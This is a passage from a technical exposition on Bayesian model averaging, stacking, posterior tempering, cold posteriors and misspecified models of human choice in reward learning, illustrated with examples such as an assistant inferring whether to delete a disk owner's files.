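With ten equally weighted candidates, keeping all of them raises the learner's total score by at most log 10, or about 2.3, compared with having known the best one from the start. The increase from choosing one candidate has no such limit. Suppose people prefer response A to response B in 60% of comparisons. One candidate predicts exactly that, but the learner commits to another that predicts 90%. Each comparison then adds an average of 0.31 more to the score than it would have under the right candidate, or 311 over a thousand comparisons. Choosing the right candidate would have lowered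 the score by at most 2.3 compared with keeping all ten. Committing could therefore lower the expected score only if the risk of this particular mistake were below about 0.7%. And if the chosen candidate gives some answer a probability of zero, the score becomes infinite the first time anyone gives that answer.

The guarantee covers only models with some prior weight. Models excluded by Occam's window have no prior weight, so the average can perform worse than an excluded model by any amount.

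### What averaging has gained in practice

Choosing a model by looking at the data produces false confidence. *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) describes a simulation study by Adams of 114 strategies for building a regression. The outcome was unrelated to any of the predictors, so the p-value (the chance of getting a fit at least this good by luck alone) should have averaged 0.5. Every strategy that used a standard method of selecting variables had an average p-value below 0.01.

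Draper's main example is a forecast of the oil price. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University assembled 43 economists and energy experts, who ran ten econometric models under twelve scenarios. They warned readers not to treat any projection as a forecast, but their report concentrated on one "reference" scenario. Under that scenario, the models' projections for 1986 averaged $39 a barrel, with a 90% band from $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper cites an estimate that governments and companies had invested $500 billion based on such forecasts.

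Draper then averaged over all twelve scenarios, giving the reference one a probability of 0.32, and added an allowance for each model's forecasting error. The result had a mean of $46 and a 90% range from $20 to $92. Its centre was further from the actual price of $13 than before, and that price still fell just below the first percentile, so averaging hardly predicted the collapse. But it made a low price conceivable, which the narrow band had not, and Draper argues that decision makers would have hedged much more if they had seen the wider range. He chose the scenario probabilities himself, long after the price was known, although other choices gave similar results.

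To show where the width comes from, Draper splits the variance of an averaged forecast into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid D) = \sum_k w_k\, \sigma_k^2 + \sum_k w_k\, (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2$$

Model k has mean μ_k and variance σ_k², and μ̄ is the averaged mean. The first sum is the uncertainty within the models, and the second measures the differences between them. Choosing one model sets the second sum to zero. In the oil forecast, about 40% of the variance came from differences between scenarios, 40% from differences between models within the same scenario, and 20% from the models' own forecasting error.

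Models can also fit all the data almost equally well and give different predictions for the case that matters. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986 after a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. The night before, engineers had discussed whether cold would damage the rubber O-rings that sealed these joints. The forecast was 31 °F, and none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53 °F. An earlier analysis used a single logistic curve to estimate the probability of erosion in a joint's main O-ring at 31 °F, with a mean of 0.88 and a 90% interval from 0.5 to 1. Draper averaged six models. Five of them fitted the earlier flights almost identically, yet their mean estimates at 31 °F ranged from 0.54 to 0.97. The sixth, in which temperature had no effect, had a posterior probability of only 0.005. The averaged mean was still 0.88, but the interval widened to 0.33–1,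 and the variance was more than double that of the logistic model alone.

Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, tested the method on held-out data. One example used a trial with 312 liver patients. They dropped eight patients with missing values, split the rest into two halves with 61 deaths in each, fitted survival models to one half and scored them on the other. Sroka and colleagues give the log scores, where lower is better, as 217.1 for the averaged model, 220.7 for a model chosen by stepwise selection and 221.6 for the single most probable model. Spread over 61 deaths, the gap of 3.6 between the averaged and stepwise models means that, at a typical death, the averaged model gave about 6% more probability to the patient who died.

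That gain is real but small, and it comes from a single random split. Hoeting and colleagues also noted that 81% of the patients whom averaging placed in the high-risk group died, compared with 75% for the stepwise model and 72% for the most probable model. In a published comment, Draper called the result "hardly a rousing victory" and calculated that each percentage had a standard error of five or six points.

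Their other test predicted body fat from 13 body measurements, using data on 251 people. The most probable model had only 14% of the posterior probability. Draper reanalysed the data and found that a plain regression on all 13 measurements produced 90% prediction intervals that contained 86.4% of the held-out cases, give or take 3.3 points. This was better than any of the standard selection methods, but not better than averaging. In simulated data ten times as large, the same regression's coverage was 89.2%. As a rule of thumb, Draper suggests that averaging helps little when there are many observations for each predictor. But in large educational surveys, Kaplan and Lee (2018) found that averaging predicted better than any of the submodels, on both coverage and log score.

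### Averaging is not combination

Domingos (2000), in *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem*, found that Bayesian model averaging did worse than bagging at combining sets of classification rules. Bagging trains a model on each of many resampled copies of the data and gives every model one vote. According to Monteith, Carroll and colleagues (2011), in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, the average accuracy over 26 data sets was 78.7% for bagging, 76.9% for a single model and 76.6% for Bayesian averaging. Bagging was ahead on 19 of the 26. Domingos attributed the result to overfitting.

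Monteith and colleagues show how uneven the weights can be. Take two classifiers, one of which labels 95 of 100 examples correctly and the other 94. If we assume each errs at its own observed rate, Bayes' rule makes the more accurate one 17 times as probable as the other because of a single example. With weights this uneven, averaging is nearly the same as choosing one model, and chance can decide which model that is. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, re-examined a well-known comparison of nine models of the economy in which one model had received a probability of 0.99. They resampled the data 1,000 times. In 35% of the resamples some model had a probability above 0.99, but these models included five different ones.

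But averaging doesn't always overfit. In *Why Averaging Classifiers Can Protect Against Overfitting*, Freund et al. studied a classifier that averages over every available hypothesis, with weights that fall exponentially with training error. They proved that its predictions are much more stable than those of the best single hypothesis.

Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, replied to Domingos that the method was doing exactly what it should. He called it "soft model selection". Its formula assumes that exactly one of the hypotheses generated all the data, and the weights represent uncertainty about which one, which disappears as data accumulate. In Minka's example, a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of three overlapping circles, and each circle is one hypothesis about the class. An equal vote among the three is always right, but Bayesian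 averaging gradually puts all its weight on the circle that fits slightly better, so its accuracy falls as the data grow. Even if two hypotheses had error rates of 20% and 19.99%, the second would eventually get all the weight.

The same thing can happen with human preferences. Suppose one candidate reward predicts that people will choose the shorter of two answers 90% of the time, and another predicts that they will choose the longer one 90% of the time. The annotators disagree with one another, and the shorter answer wins 52 of 100 comparisons. Each comparison changes the odds by a factor of 9, so the lead of four makes the first candidate 9⁴ = 6,561 times as probable as the second. The average now predicts that the shorter answer will win about 90% of the time. If the true rate is 52%, its expected log score is 1.16 per comparison, which is worse than the 0.69 from mixing the two candidates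 almost equally. The log(1/w) bound still holds because the average has done nearly as well as the better candidate, but the bound doesn't limit how much worse the average can do than a mixture that beats both candidates.

Stacking looks for that mixture directly. Yao and colleagues choose the weights that would have best predicted each observation from all the others:

$$\max_{w}\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_k w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k), \qquad w_k \ge 0,\; \sum_k w_k = 1$$

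Here y₋ᵢ stands for all the data except yᵢ. With more data, these weights approach the best mixture of the models, whereas Bayesian averaging approaches the single model closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the right result if one of the models is true. In the example of the short and long answers, stacking gives the first candidate a weight of 0.525.

Clarke (2003), in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, tested when each method is more accurate. He used three regression models, each with three explanatory variables and none in common, and simulated datasets of 100 observations from four different true models. The table gives the squared error of the estimated coefficients, so lower is better.

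| Variables in the true model | Bayesian averaging | Stacking | Choosing the most probable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly those of one candidate | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.03 |
| Some from each of the three candidates | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Some from two candidates, and one that no candidate has | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Some from one candidate, and two that no candidate has | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

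Bayesian averaging and choosing one model give almost the same error in every row, as one would expect if averaging had already put most of the weight on one candidate. Stacking does better when the true distribution is a blend of several candidates and slightly worse when it isn't. But a weighted mixture of the candidates can't reproduce every true distribution. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) gives the example of convolutions, which are the distributions of sums of independent random quantities.

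Minka's remedy was to keep Bayes' rule but make each hypothesis a combination of models. Monteith and colleagues tried this on 50 benchmark data sets. Their Bayesian combination averaged 83.9% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for boosting and 82.8% for bagging (two other ways of combining classifiers), and 81.6% for ordinary Bayesian averaging. This supports Minka's diagnosis, although two of the data sets account for about 70% of the gap between bagging and ordinary averaging.

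### From better predictions to better actions

Much of this applies directly to reward learning. Madigan and Raftery allow Δ to be the utility of a course of action, and Hoeting and colleagues advise choosing the action with the highest average utility. If the utility is the reward, this means choosing the action with the highest posterior mean reward. The log(1/w) bound also holds for any learner that predicts human choices from a weighted set of reward functions, so a learner that keeps ten of them will never predict much worse than the best of the ten.

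The bound applies only to the learner's predictions, not to the actions it bases on them. Suppose the disk owner's past choices were equally probable under H1 and H2. H1 alone then predicts such choices exactly as well as the average does, so choosing H1 doesn't worsen the log score. But the assistant that chooses H1 still deletes everything and loses 8.6 in expected reward. Averaging doesn't limit total regret either. An assistant that faces the same unresolved question on a hundred disks takes the middle action each time. If H1 is true, its total reward is 300 lower than that of someone who knew the truth, even though its predictions of the owner's choices were as good as anyone's. It had no better option given its evidence, but the shortfall has no fixed limit like log 10.

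Better predictions can also leave the decision unchanged. Draper's averaged model of the O-rings described the uncertainty more accurately than the single logistic curve, but both implied that launching at 31 °F was unacceptably dangerous.

Oil investors were paid according to the quantity the models forecast, so a better forecast had a fairly direct value. A reward learner's predictions are scored against people's choices, but the value of its actions depends on a reward that is never observed. This difference matters especially for stacking, because if two reward functions predict the same choices, every division of weight between them gets the same score, including one that gives all the weight to H1 and none to H2. Bayes' rule would have kept their weights in the same ratio as in the prior. Stacking can improve a forecast of people's choices, but a learner that used the stacked weights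 as probabilities when averaging rewards could therefore delete the precious files without lowering its predictive score.

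## Why does a posterior become confident in a wrong answer?

Bayes' rule keeps a learner's confidence in proportion to the evidence only if one of the learner's hypotheses describes how the data arose. If none does, the model is misspecified, which is almost always the case in practice according to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026). The posterior still narrows as data accumulate, but possibly around a bad answer, or by chance around one of two equally bad answers.

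### The nearest hypothesis wins

Each observed choice changes the odds between two reward functions, and on a logarithmic scale the changes add up:

$$\log\frac{P(r_1 \mid D)}{P(r_2 \mid D)} = \log\frac{P(r_1)}{P(r_2)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(c_i \mid r_1)}{P(c_i \mid r_2)}$$

As independent choices accumulate, the average of the terms in the sum approaches KL(g‖p₂) − KL(g‖p₁), where g is the true distribution of choices and p₁ and p₂ are the distributions that r₁ and r₂ predict. If p₁ is nearer to g in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the odds on r₁ grow exponentially, whether or not r₁ is true. Jewson traces this result to Berk (1966) and to Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012). For a continuous parameter, under some regularity conditions, the posterior still approaches a bell curve, but the curve is centred on the value whose predictions are nearest to g instead of on the true value.

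"Nearest" refers to predicted choices, so the winning reward function can still recommend a worse action than its rival.

The posterior can also have the wrong width. For a single parameter, let H be the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood at the nearest value, and let J be the variance of its slope across observations. After n observations, the posterior has a variance of about 1/(nH), but the estimate at its centre has a variance of J/(nH²) across datasets. With several parameters, the second variance becomes the matrix H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n, known as the sandwich covariance. If the model is correct, J equals H and the two variances agree.

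Suppose a learner estimates an average from noisy ratings and assumes the noise variance is 1 when it is really 4. The noise's standard deviation is then twice what the learner assumes, so the estimate is typically off by twice as much as the posterior implies. A 95% interval contains the right value only 67% of the time, however many ratings the learner collects. Jewson, who cites Müller (2013) on this failure, points out that more data reduces the influence of a bad prior but generally not that of a bad likelihood.

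### Two equally wrong hypotheses

A learner can become falsely certain even when the data contain nothing to be certain about. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a small example that can be restated as a poll. People are evenly split between A and B, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that 20% of people prefer A or that 80% do. It starts with equal probability on each, and both are wrong by the same amount. Each answer for A multiplies the odds on the 80% hypothesis by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each answer for B multiplies them by 1/4. If A is ahead by d answers, the odds on the 80% hypothesis are 4^d to 1.

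When each answer is equally likely to favour either hypothesis, the two rarely finish exactly level. The lead has a standard deviation of √n, which is 10 after 100 answers, and a lead of 10 gives odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. In about 37% of 100-answer polls, the learner ends up with odds of at least a million to one in favour of a hypothesis that is no better than its rival. In 76%, one hypothesis has a probability above 0.99. The average lead per answer shrinks towards zero as answers accumulate, but the posterior depends on the total lead, which tends to grow.

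A learner that allowed every percentage from 20 to 80 would avoid this, because its hypotheses would include 50%. Grünwald and van Ommen warn that a continuous range isn't always enough. To learn as fast as it would with a correct model, the learner needs a set of hypotheses that also includes every mixture of those hypotheses' predictions, which is rarely practical.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, calculated how the problem grows with the amount of data. They tossed a fair coin in their example and compared two hypotheses, both wrong: that it lands heads 40% of the time, and that it lands heads 60% of the time. The chance that the posterior probability of each hypothesis is between 0.01 and 0.99 is 27% after 1,000 tosses, 2.8% after 100,000 and 0.9% after a million. In the limit, all the probability goes to one hypothesis, and each is equally likely to receive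 it.

Exact ties are unusual, but near-ties cause similar trouble. Suppose a coin is fair and the two hypotheses are that it lands heads 42% or 60% of the time. The 42% hypothesis is closer to the truth, so its probability eventually approaches 1. Yet after 1,000 tosses, the 60% hypothesis has a probability above 0.99 in 14.8% of datasets. Each toss moves the log odds by about 0.36 toward one hypothesis or the other, but the average movement toward the better one is only 0.007. After about 160 tosses, chance variation is typically large enough to push the odds past 99 to 1. The average drift becomes twice as large as chance variation only after about 9,600 tosses. As Yang and Zhu put it, the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". They found no such problem when both hypotheses were wrong in the same direction, such as 40% and 42%.

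### False certainty in evolutionary trees and brain scans

Yang and Zhu were trying to explain a puzzle in phylogenetics, the study of how species are related. Bayesian methods often give an evolutionary tree a probability close to 1, yet the same data sometimes lead to different trees under different models of evolution. An early analysis gave its tree of five ape species a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 DNA sites.

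To test their explanation, they simulated DNA for four species from a known tree with one very short inner branch. Some sites in the simulated DNA evolved faster than others, but they analyzed it as if every site evolved at the same rate. The table shows how often the posterior was badly wrong across 1,000 datasets of each length.

| DNA sites | True tree has probability below 1% | A wrong tree has probability above 99% |
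|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

Going from 1,000 sites to 10,000 made it about four times as common for a wrong tree to get more than 99% posterior probability. If the probabilities were calibrated, this would happen in fewer than 1% of datasets. An analyst can't tell from a sharper posterior whether there is now enough data to trust it.

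Oelrich and colleagues resampled a well-known comparison of economic models and got confident support for five different models. They found the same instability in a study of brain scans that tested which of three brain regions receives the signal when people hear speech. With 25 subjects, one region had a posterior probability of 1.00. When they resampled the subjects, some samples gave conclusive support to a different region.

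They also worked out what makes this likely. The Bayes factor B₁₂ is the ratio by which the data change the odds between two models. For two linear regressions that assume the same noise variance σ², when the true variance is σ*², its logarithm varies between datasets with variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\log B_{12}) = \frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{\lVert \hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_2 \rVert^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^2 \lVert H_1 - H_2 \rVert_F^2$$

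Here μ̂₁ and μ̂₂ are the best approximations to the truth that the two models can produce. The matrices H₁ and H₂ turn the data into fitted values, and the last factor measures the flexibility that the models don't share. The formula depends on the distance between the models and not directly on how wrong they are, although very wrong models can be farther apart. Assuming too little noise increases both terms.

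A reward learner that compares a few sharply different reward functions may be prone to overconfidence, because the first term is large in such a comparison. Oelrich and colleagues expect less overconfidence when the models overlap heavily, as they do when analysts choose which variables to include in a regression.

### Good forecasts from bad models

Overlap doesn't always help. In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments, the learner averaged over linear regressions that used the first p explanatory variables, for every p up to 50 or 100. In half of the observations, chosen at random, the researchers set all the variables and the outcome to zero. In the other half, the outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four variables, plus noise. The models therefore included the correct formula and were wrong only in assuming that the noise was equally large in every observation.

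The posterior moved towards models with far too many variables, even though the zero points lie exactly on the line the learner should find. Averaged over 30 runs, its squared error was about three times that of the best model until about 100 observations, and it underestimated this error. Recovery took much longer with 100 candidate variables than with 50. When the noise really was constant, the same method worked very well with either number.

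Grünwald and van Ommen call their setup "evilly chosen" and leave open whether real data often behave this way. Several standard criteria for choosing a model, including forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data, so the failure isn't limited to Bayesian methods.

The average's guarantee on the log score held throughout. The posterior mixed many poor regression lines and still forecast the outcome's whole distribution better than any single regression could. A reward learner's average could likewise forecast people's choices well while most of the probability lay on bad reward functions.

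### Counting the same evidence ten times

Multiplying the probabilities of separate observations is correct only if they are independent given the reward function. Suppose the disk assistant starts with even odds on H1 and H2, then reads a remark from the owner that is 1.5 times as probable under H1 as under H2. This should raise the probability of H1 to 0.6. But the owner pasted the remark into ten notes, and the assistant treats them as ten independent remarks. The odds on H1 become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of 0.983. At that probability the assistant mistakenly deletes everything old, and six copies would have been enough to make it do so.

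Partly dependent answers do less harm than fully dependent ones. If every pair of answers has correlation ρ, the average of n answers is as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, ten answers give about the same precision as 3.6 independent ones.

Dependence could also explain the overconfident evolutionary trees, because neighbouring DNA sites can influence each other. Yang and Zhu doubted that it was the main cause, because dependence should be stronger within genes, where sites interact more, yet the DNA between genes gives more extreme probabilities.

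### Making the data count for less

A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power w below one:

$$P_w(r \mid D) \propto P(D \mid r)^{w}\, P(r)$$

With w = 0.1, the disk assistant's ten copies count as one remark, and the probability of H1 is 0.6 again. But this weight also weakens good evidence. Suppose the owner then says something new that is 20 times as probable under H1 as under the alternative. The odds should be 1.5 × 20 = 30, which makes the fast action best. The tempered odds are about 2, because 20 to the power 0.1 is 1.35. The assistant therefore takes the middle action and gives up 2.1 in expected reward.

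Jewson describes a justification for tempering that doesn't require any hypothesis to be true. The ordinary posterior minimises the average negative log-likelihood plus the KL divergence from the prior, and tempering multiplies the first term by w. The penalised objective for language models has the same form, with reward in place of the log-likelihood. But this justification works for any w, so w has to be chosen on other grounds.

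In the evenly split poll, a fixed power w only delays the false certainty. With w = 0.1, a lead of 10 after 100 answers gives odds of 4 to 1 instead of a million to one. But after 10,000 answers a typical lead is 100, and the tempered odds are again a million to one. The odds stay moderate only if w shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of answers. A learner that shrinks w this way can still find a good hypothesis. If 80% of people prefer A, the lead after 100 answers is about 60, and with w = 0.1 the tempered odds are 4⁶, or about 4,000 to 1.

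*Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) studies powers that depend on the data and may shrink as the data grow. It covers continuous parameters rather than a pair of hypotheses, but the rate 1/√n matters there too. If the power shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the tempered posterior still approaches a bell curve around the maximum-likelihood estimate. If it shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the posterior mean is also practically as good an estimate as the maximum-likelihood one. If it shrinks at 1/√n or faster, the prior pulls the mean away from the maximum-likelihood estimate by an amount that matters compared with sampling error. These guarantees cover the posterior's shape and centre, but not whether the chosen power gives it a width that correctly reflects the uncertainty.

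If the learner is overconfident about one parameter but not another, raising the likelihood to a single power cannot correct the posterior's width for both. Jewson mentions methods that adjust the curvature of the log-likelihood separately in each direction, so that the posterior's covariance matches the sandwich covariance.

### Choosing the power from the data

The obvious way to choose w is to see which value makes the average forecast best. Grünwald and van Ommen found that this tends to choose values close to 1, because a misspecified average can forecast well while its members are poor. Their alternative, SafeBayes, scores the members:

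$$\hat w = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P_w(\cdot \mid D_{i-1})}\big[-\log P(c_i \mid r)\big]$$

For each candidate power, SafeBayes goes through the choices in order, computing the tempered posterior from the earlier choices before each new one. It then records the average log score, on the new choice, of hypotheses drawn at random from that posterior. If most of the posterior weight is on hypotheses that make nearly the same prediction, this is almost the same as the score of the average forecast. If the posterior mixes very different hypotheses, the recorded score is worse than the average forecast's, so SafeBayes tends to choose a smaller power.

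In the regressions with the zero points, SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations as with correct data to reach a given squared error. That is about as good as possible, since half of the observations carried almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did only slightly worse than the ordinary posterior. Its main drawback is the amount of computation, because it needs a new posterior for every observation at each of 25 candidate powers.

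Grünwald proved in 2012 that if the likelihood is raised to the power SafeBayes chooses, the average of the successive posteriors concentrates on the nearest hypothesis. The proof does not cover the final posterior by itself. It requires a prior with enough weight near that hypothesis and a limit on how much one observation can change the odds. Boltzmann-rational choice satisfies the second condition if rewards are bounded and the rationality coefficient is fixed.

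SafeBayes can't help with the evenly split poll, though. It looks for the power that leads to good hypotheses, but the 20% and 80% hypotheses have the same expected score on the next answer. Every power therefore has the same expected total, so the power it selects depends on chance, and the algorithm doesn't favor keeping both hypotheses.

Ray and colleagues compared five ways of choosing the likelihood's power in simulated regressions with 100, 1,000 and 5,000 observations. In one version, they made the model wrong by leaving out a relevant variable. SafeBayes and ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation gave roughly constant powers. When the model was wrong, a Bayesian form of cross-validation that scores the whole forecast distribution gave powers that shrank about as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of observations, so the data would never outweigh the prior.

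Selecting the power by its squared error on held-out data gave an effectively infinite power about half the time, whether or not the model was correct. An infinite power reduces the posterior to a single point, the maximum-likelihood estimate. Bayesian cross-validation also gave an effectively infinite power for every model that Ray and colleagues fitted to wage data on 28,155 American men. So a developer who tunes the power for predictive accuracy, hoping to restore lost uncertainty, may instead remove whatever uncertainty is left.

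Choosing a power is harder still if the learner also chooses what data to collect. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (Li and Luo, 2026) studies programs that look for the highest point of an unknown function by choosing where to measure next. Such a program measures mostly near the best point found so far, so it can become overconfident in the region that guides its next choice.

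In one example, the function had two equally high peaks of about 0.93. By the tenth step, a program with the power w set to 0.1 had found one of them and recorded a noisy value of 0.97, while programs with w = 0.5 and w = 1 had found nothing above 0.82. This is only one example, and Li and Luo's bounds on regret show that too much tempering is also harmful. They suggest lowering w when prediction errors are larger than the stated uncertainty and raising it towards one as calibration improves. A reward learner that chooses which comparisons to show people could adjust w in this way using its errors in predicting their answers, but it never observes its errors about the reward.

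### Coarsening and bagging

A coarsened posterior, which Jewson credits to Miller and Dunson (2018), assumes only that the model could have produced data close to the observed data, not exactly those data. A common approximation is a tempered posterior with power a/(a + n), so that n observations never count for more than a. With a = 100, a typical lead in the evenly split poll gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 after 100 answers but only 4 to 1 after 10,000. One drawback is that the posterior for a continuous parameter stops narrowing, even if the model is correct. Someone also has to choose a, which means deciding in advance how wrong the model might be.

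Oelrich and colleagues mention bagging as a way to make Bayesian inference more robust. The learner computes a posterior for each of many resampled copies of the data, then averages them. Suppose A leads by 55 to 45 in the poll. The posterior from each resample is confident, but they don't all favour the same hypothesis, so the averaged probability of the 80% hypothesis is about 0.84, compared with 0.999999 without bagging. Over many such polls, the bagged probability is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. Yang and Zhu report the same spread for a related method based on resampling. A steady 0.5 would be more satisfying, but extreme values are rare.

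Bagging takes extra computation and makes the posterior too wide when the model is correct. The variance of the averaged posterior includes both the ordinary posterior variance and the variation between resamples. With a correct model and plenty of data, these are about equal, so the total is about twice the ordinary variance.

Bagging also fails to detect copied evidence. If the disk assistant resamples its ten copies of the owner's remark, it gets ten copies every time, and the probability stays at 0.983. Resampling works only if the units are independent, such as different people rather than different answers from one person.

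### Why do sharper posteriors often predict better?

Everything so far suggests that a learner should trust its data less than Bayes' rule implies. Experiments with neural networks often show the opposite. In these experiments a posterior over the network's weights θ has a temperature T:

$$P_T(\theta \mid D) \propto \big[P(D \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)\big]^{1/T}$$

Setting the temperature T to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a "cold" posterior has T below 1. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) point out in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that T = 0.1 amounts to counting every observation ten times and sharpening the prior to match, which is what the disk assistant did by mistake.

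They tested one network that classified small photographs and another that classified film reviews as positive or negative. At T = 1, the Bayesian average predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. For the photographs, temperatures below 0.1 improved accuracy, log score and calibration, and even T = 0.0001 beat both the T = 1 average and the single network. For the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. When the researchers generated artificial data from the model itself, T = 1 was best, as theory predicts. So the problem came from how the model or the computation handled real data.

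Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, argued that the likelihood was wrong because curators had selected the images. Suppose they keep an image only if S independent people give it the same label. The probability of that label is then the single-person probability raised to the power S, so one recorded label carries as much evidence as S separate labels. Standard methods count it as one label, and a cold posterior roughly corrects this undercounting.

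He tested this on photographs that about 50 people had each labelled. Cold posteriors helped a lot when he used one label per image, but the benefit almost disappeared when he used all 50. As he added random errors to the labels, temperatures near 1 eventually did better. In a separate test on galaxy images, cooling helped a little on a random selection and much more on the images whose labellers agreed most. The same reasoning would apply to preference data if developers kept only the comparisons on which several annotators agreed.

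Others blame data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image, such as mirror images). *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) found no benefit from cooling without augmentation. The ordinary posterior then predicted better than a single network or an ensemble of 50. But cooling still helped when the test images were noisy. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the cold posterior effect with curation alone, with augmentation alone, and with the prior alone, so a single explanation is unlikely.

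According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), misspecification favours a cold posterior only if the ordinary posterior underfits, or doesn't follow the data closely enough. That fits both sets of results. The overconfident posteriors in the poll and the regressions followed chance patterns in the data too closely. Whether a learner should give its data more or less weight depends on how its model is wrong.

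Some of the effect comes from the approximations that large networks require. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven approximations and four families of priors on three image datasets, without data augmentation. The approximation mattered much more than the prior. Cooling helped most with methods that treat the weights as independent, an assumption that earlier work had shown can make predictions too uncertain. It made less difference to methods that train several networks and push them apart, and these also predicted better overall.

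*Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) reports the result hardest to reconcile with the case for keeping uncertainty. It studied deep Q-learning in which a network learns how valuable each action is and uses its uncertainty to decide what to try next, so uncertainty should be especially useful. Yet lowering the posterior's temperature, and so its uncertainty, raised scores in four simple video games, including the one on which the researchers had tuned their settings at T = 1. Even on a task designed to test exploration, an ensemble of point estimates did better than samples from the posterior. The members of an ensemble can still disagree, however, so this setup kept some uncertainty. The researchers also showed that the assumed error distribution was wrong and that priors closer to the weights of trained networks improved performance.

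Choosing the temperature by predictive accuracy, as these experiments allow, isn't safe for a reward learner, because lowering the temperature also sharpens the prior. Suppose H1 and H2 predict the same choices and have prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The data should therefore leave these probabilities unchanged. But at T = 0.1 the odds of 1.5 become 1.5¹⁰, and the probability of H1 rises to 0.983, just as if the assistant had counted the same remark ten times. Because both hypotheses predict the same choices, no test on people's choices could reveal the error, as is also the case with stacking.

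## How do mistaken models of human choice lead to false certainty?

The usual likelihood in reward learning describes one person with one reward function, who picks from a known set of options and makes random mistakes at a known rate. Real people don't fit any part of that description. Depending on which part is wrong, a learner may become too sure of the right reward, sure of a wrong one, or less sure than it should be.

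### Expecting too few mistakes

Researchers often leave the rationality coefficient β out of the formula, which sets it to 1, or use one value for every kind of feedback. In the earlier example, one candidate reward scores response A one unit above B, and the other scores B one unit above A. A person with β = 1 gives the wrong answer 27% of the time, so in about 12% of sets of five judgements, most of the answers are wrong. A learner that assumes β = 3 gives the wrong reward a probability of at least 0.95 in each of those sets. With the right coefficient, it would be that confident in the wrong reward in only 2% of all sets.

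Too high a coefficient can also change which reward the answers favour. Suppose someone answers nine comparisons correctly, each between responses that differ by one unit, then gets a tenth wrong where the difference is three units. A rival hypothesis is that the person values all the responses equally. With β = 1, the ten answers favour the true reward by 2.9 to 1. With β = 3, they favour the rival by 12 to 1, because under that assumption a three-unit mistake happens only about once in 8,000 comparisons. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* proves more generally that the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows.

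The paper also recommends underestimating β when in doubt, but its proofs support this less well than its simulations do. One proposition is that if the person never errs, the true reward remains a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes. However, the proof drops the denominator of the choice formula. With the denominator included, if someone always picks A because it is 0.1 units better, a reward that puts A a whole unit ahead makes those choices more likely at any positive finite β. Another proposition is that confidence rises with the assumed β, but the proof covers only the two extremes. If one candidate reward puts the chosen response ahead by 10 units and another puts it ahead by 0.1, the posterior is even at β = 0, splits 0.66 to 0.34 at β = 1, and approaches even again as β grows.

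In the simulations, the learner had to infer the values of four tile colours on a 10 × 10 grid. When the simulated people erred often, assuming β = 1 gave much worse results than estimating β. When the true β was above 1, assuming β = 1 produced a policy about as good as using the true β did, although the learned reward was less accurate. The researchers estimated β by having each person first act on four known reward functions, giving feedback five times for each. In a test with seven real people, estimating β helped with demonstrations, which slippery controls had made difficult, but made little difference to comparisons, where people rarely erred. Getting people to act on a reward function that isn't their own is harder outside a laboratory.

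Assuming a low β is more cautious, but it slows learning. In the example with A and B, a learner that assumes β = 3 reaches a probability of 0.95 once one answer leads by a single judgement. The lead must be three judgements at β = 1 and ten at β = 0.3. Assuming a low β can also make a learner ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In one simulation, people were far more reliable in comparisons than in demonstrations, and a learner that assumed β = 1 for both underestimated how informative comparisons would be.

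### Misjudging what the person could have chosen

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet concludes that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

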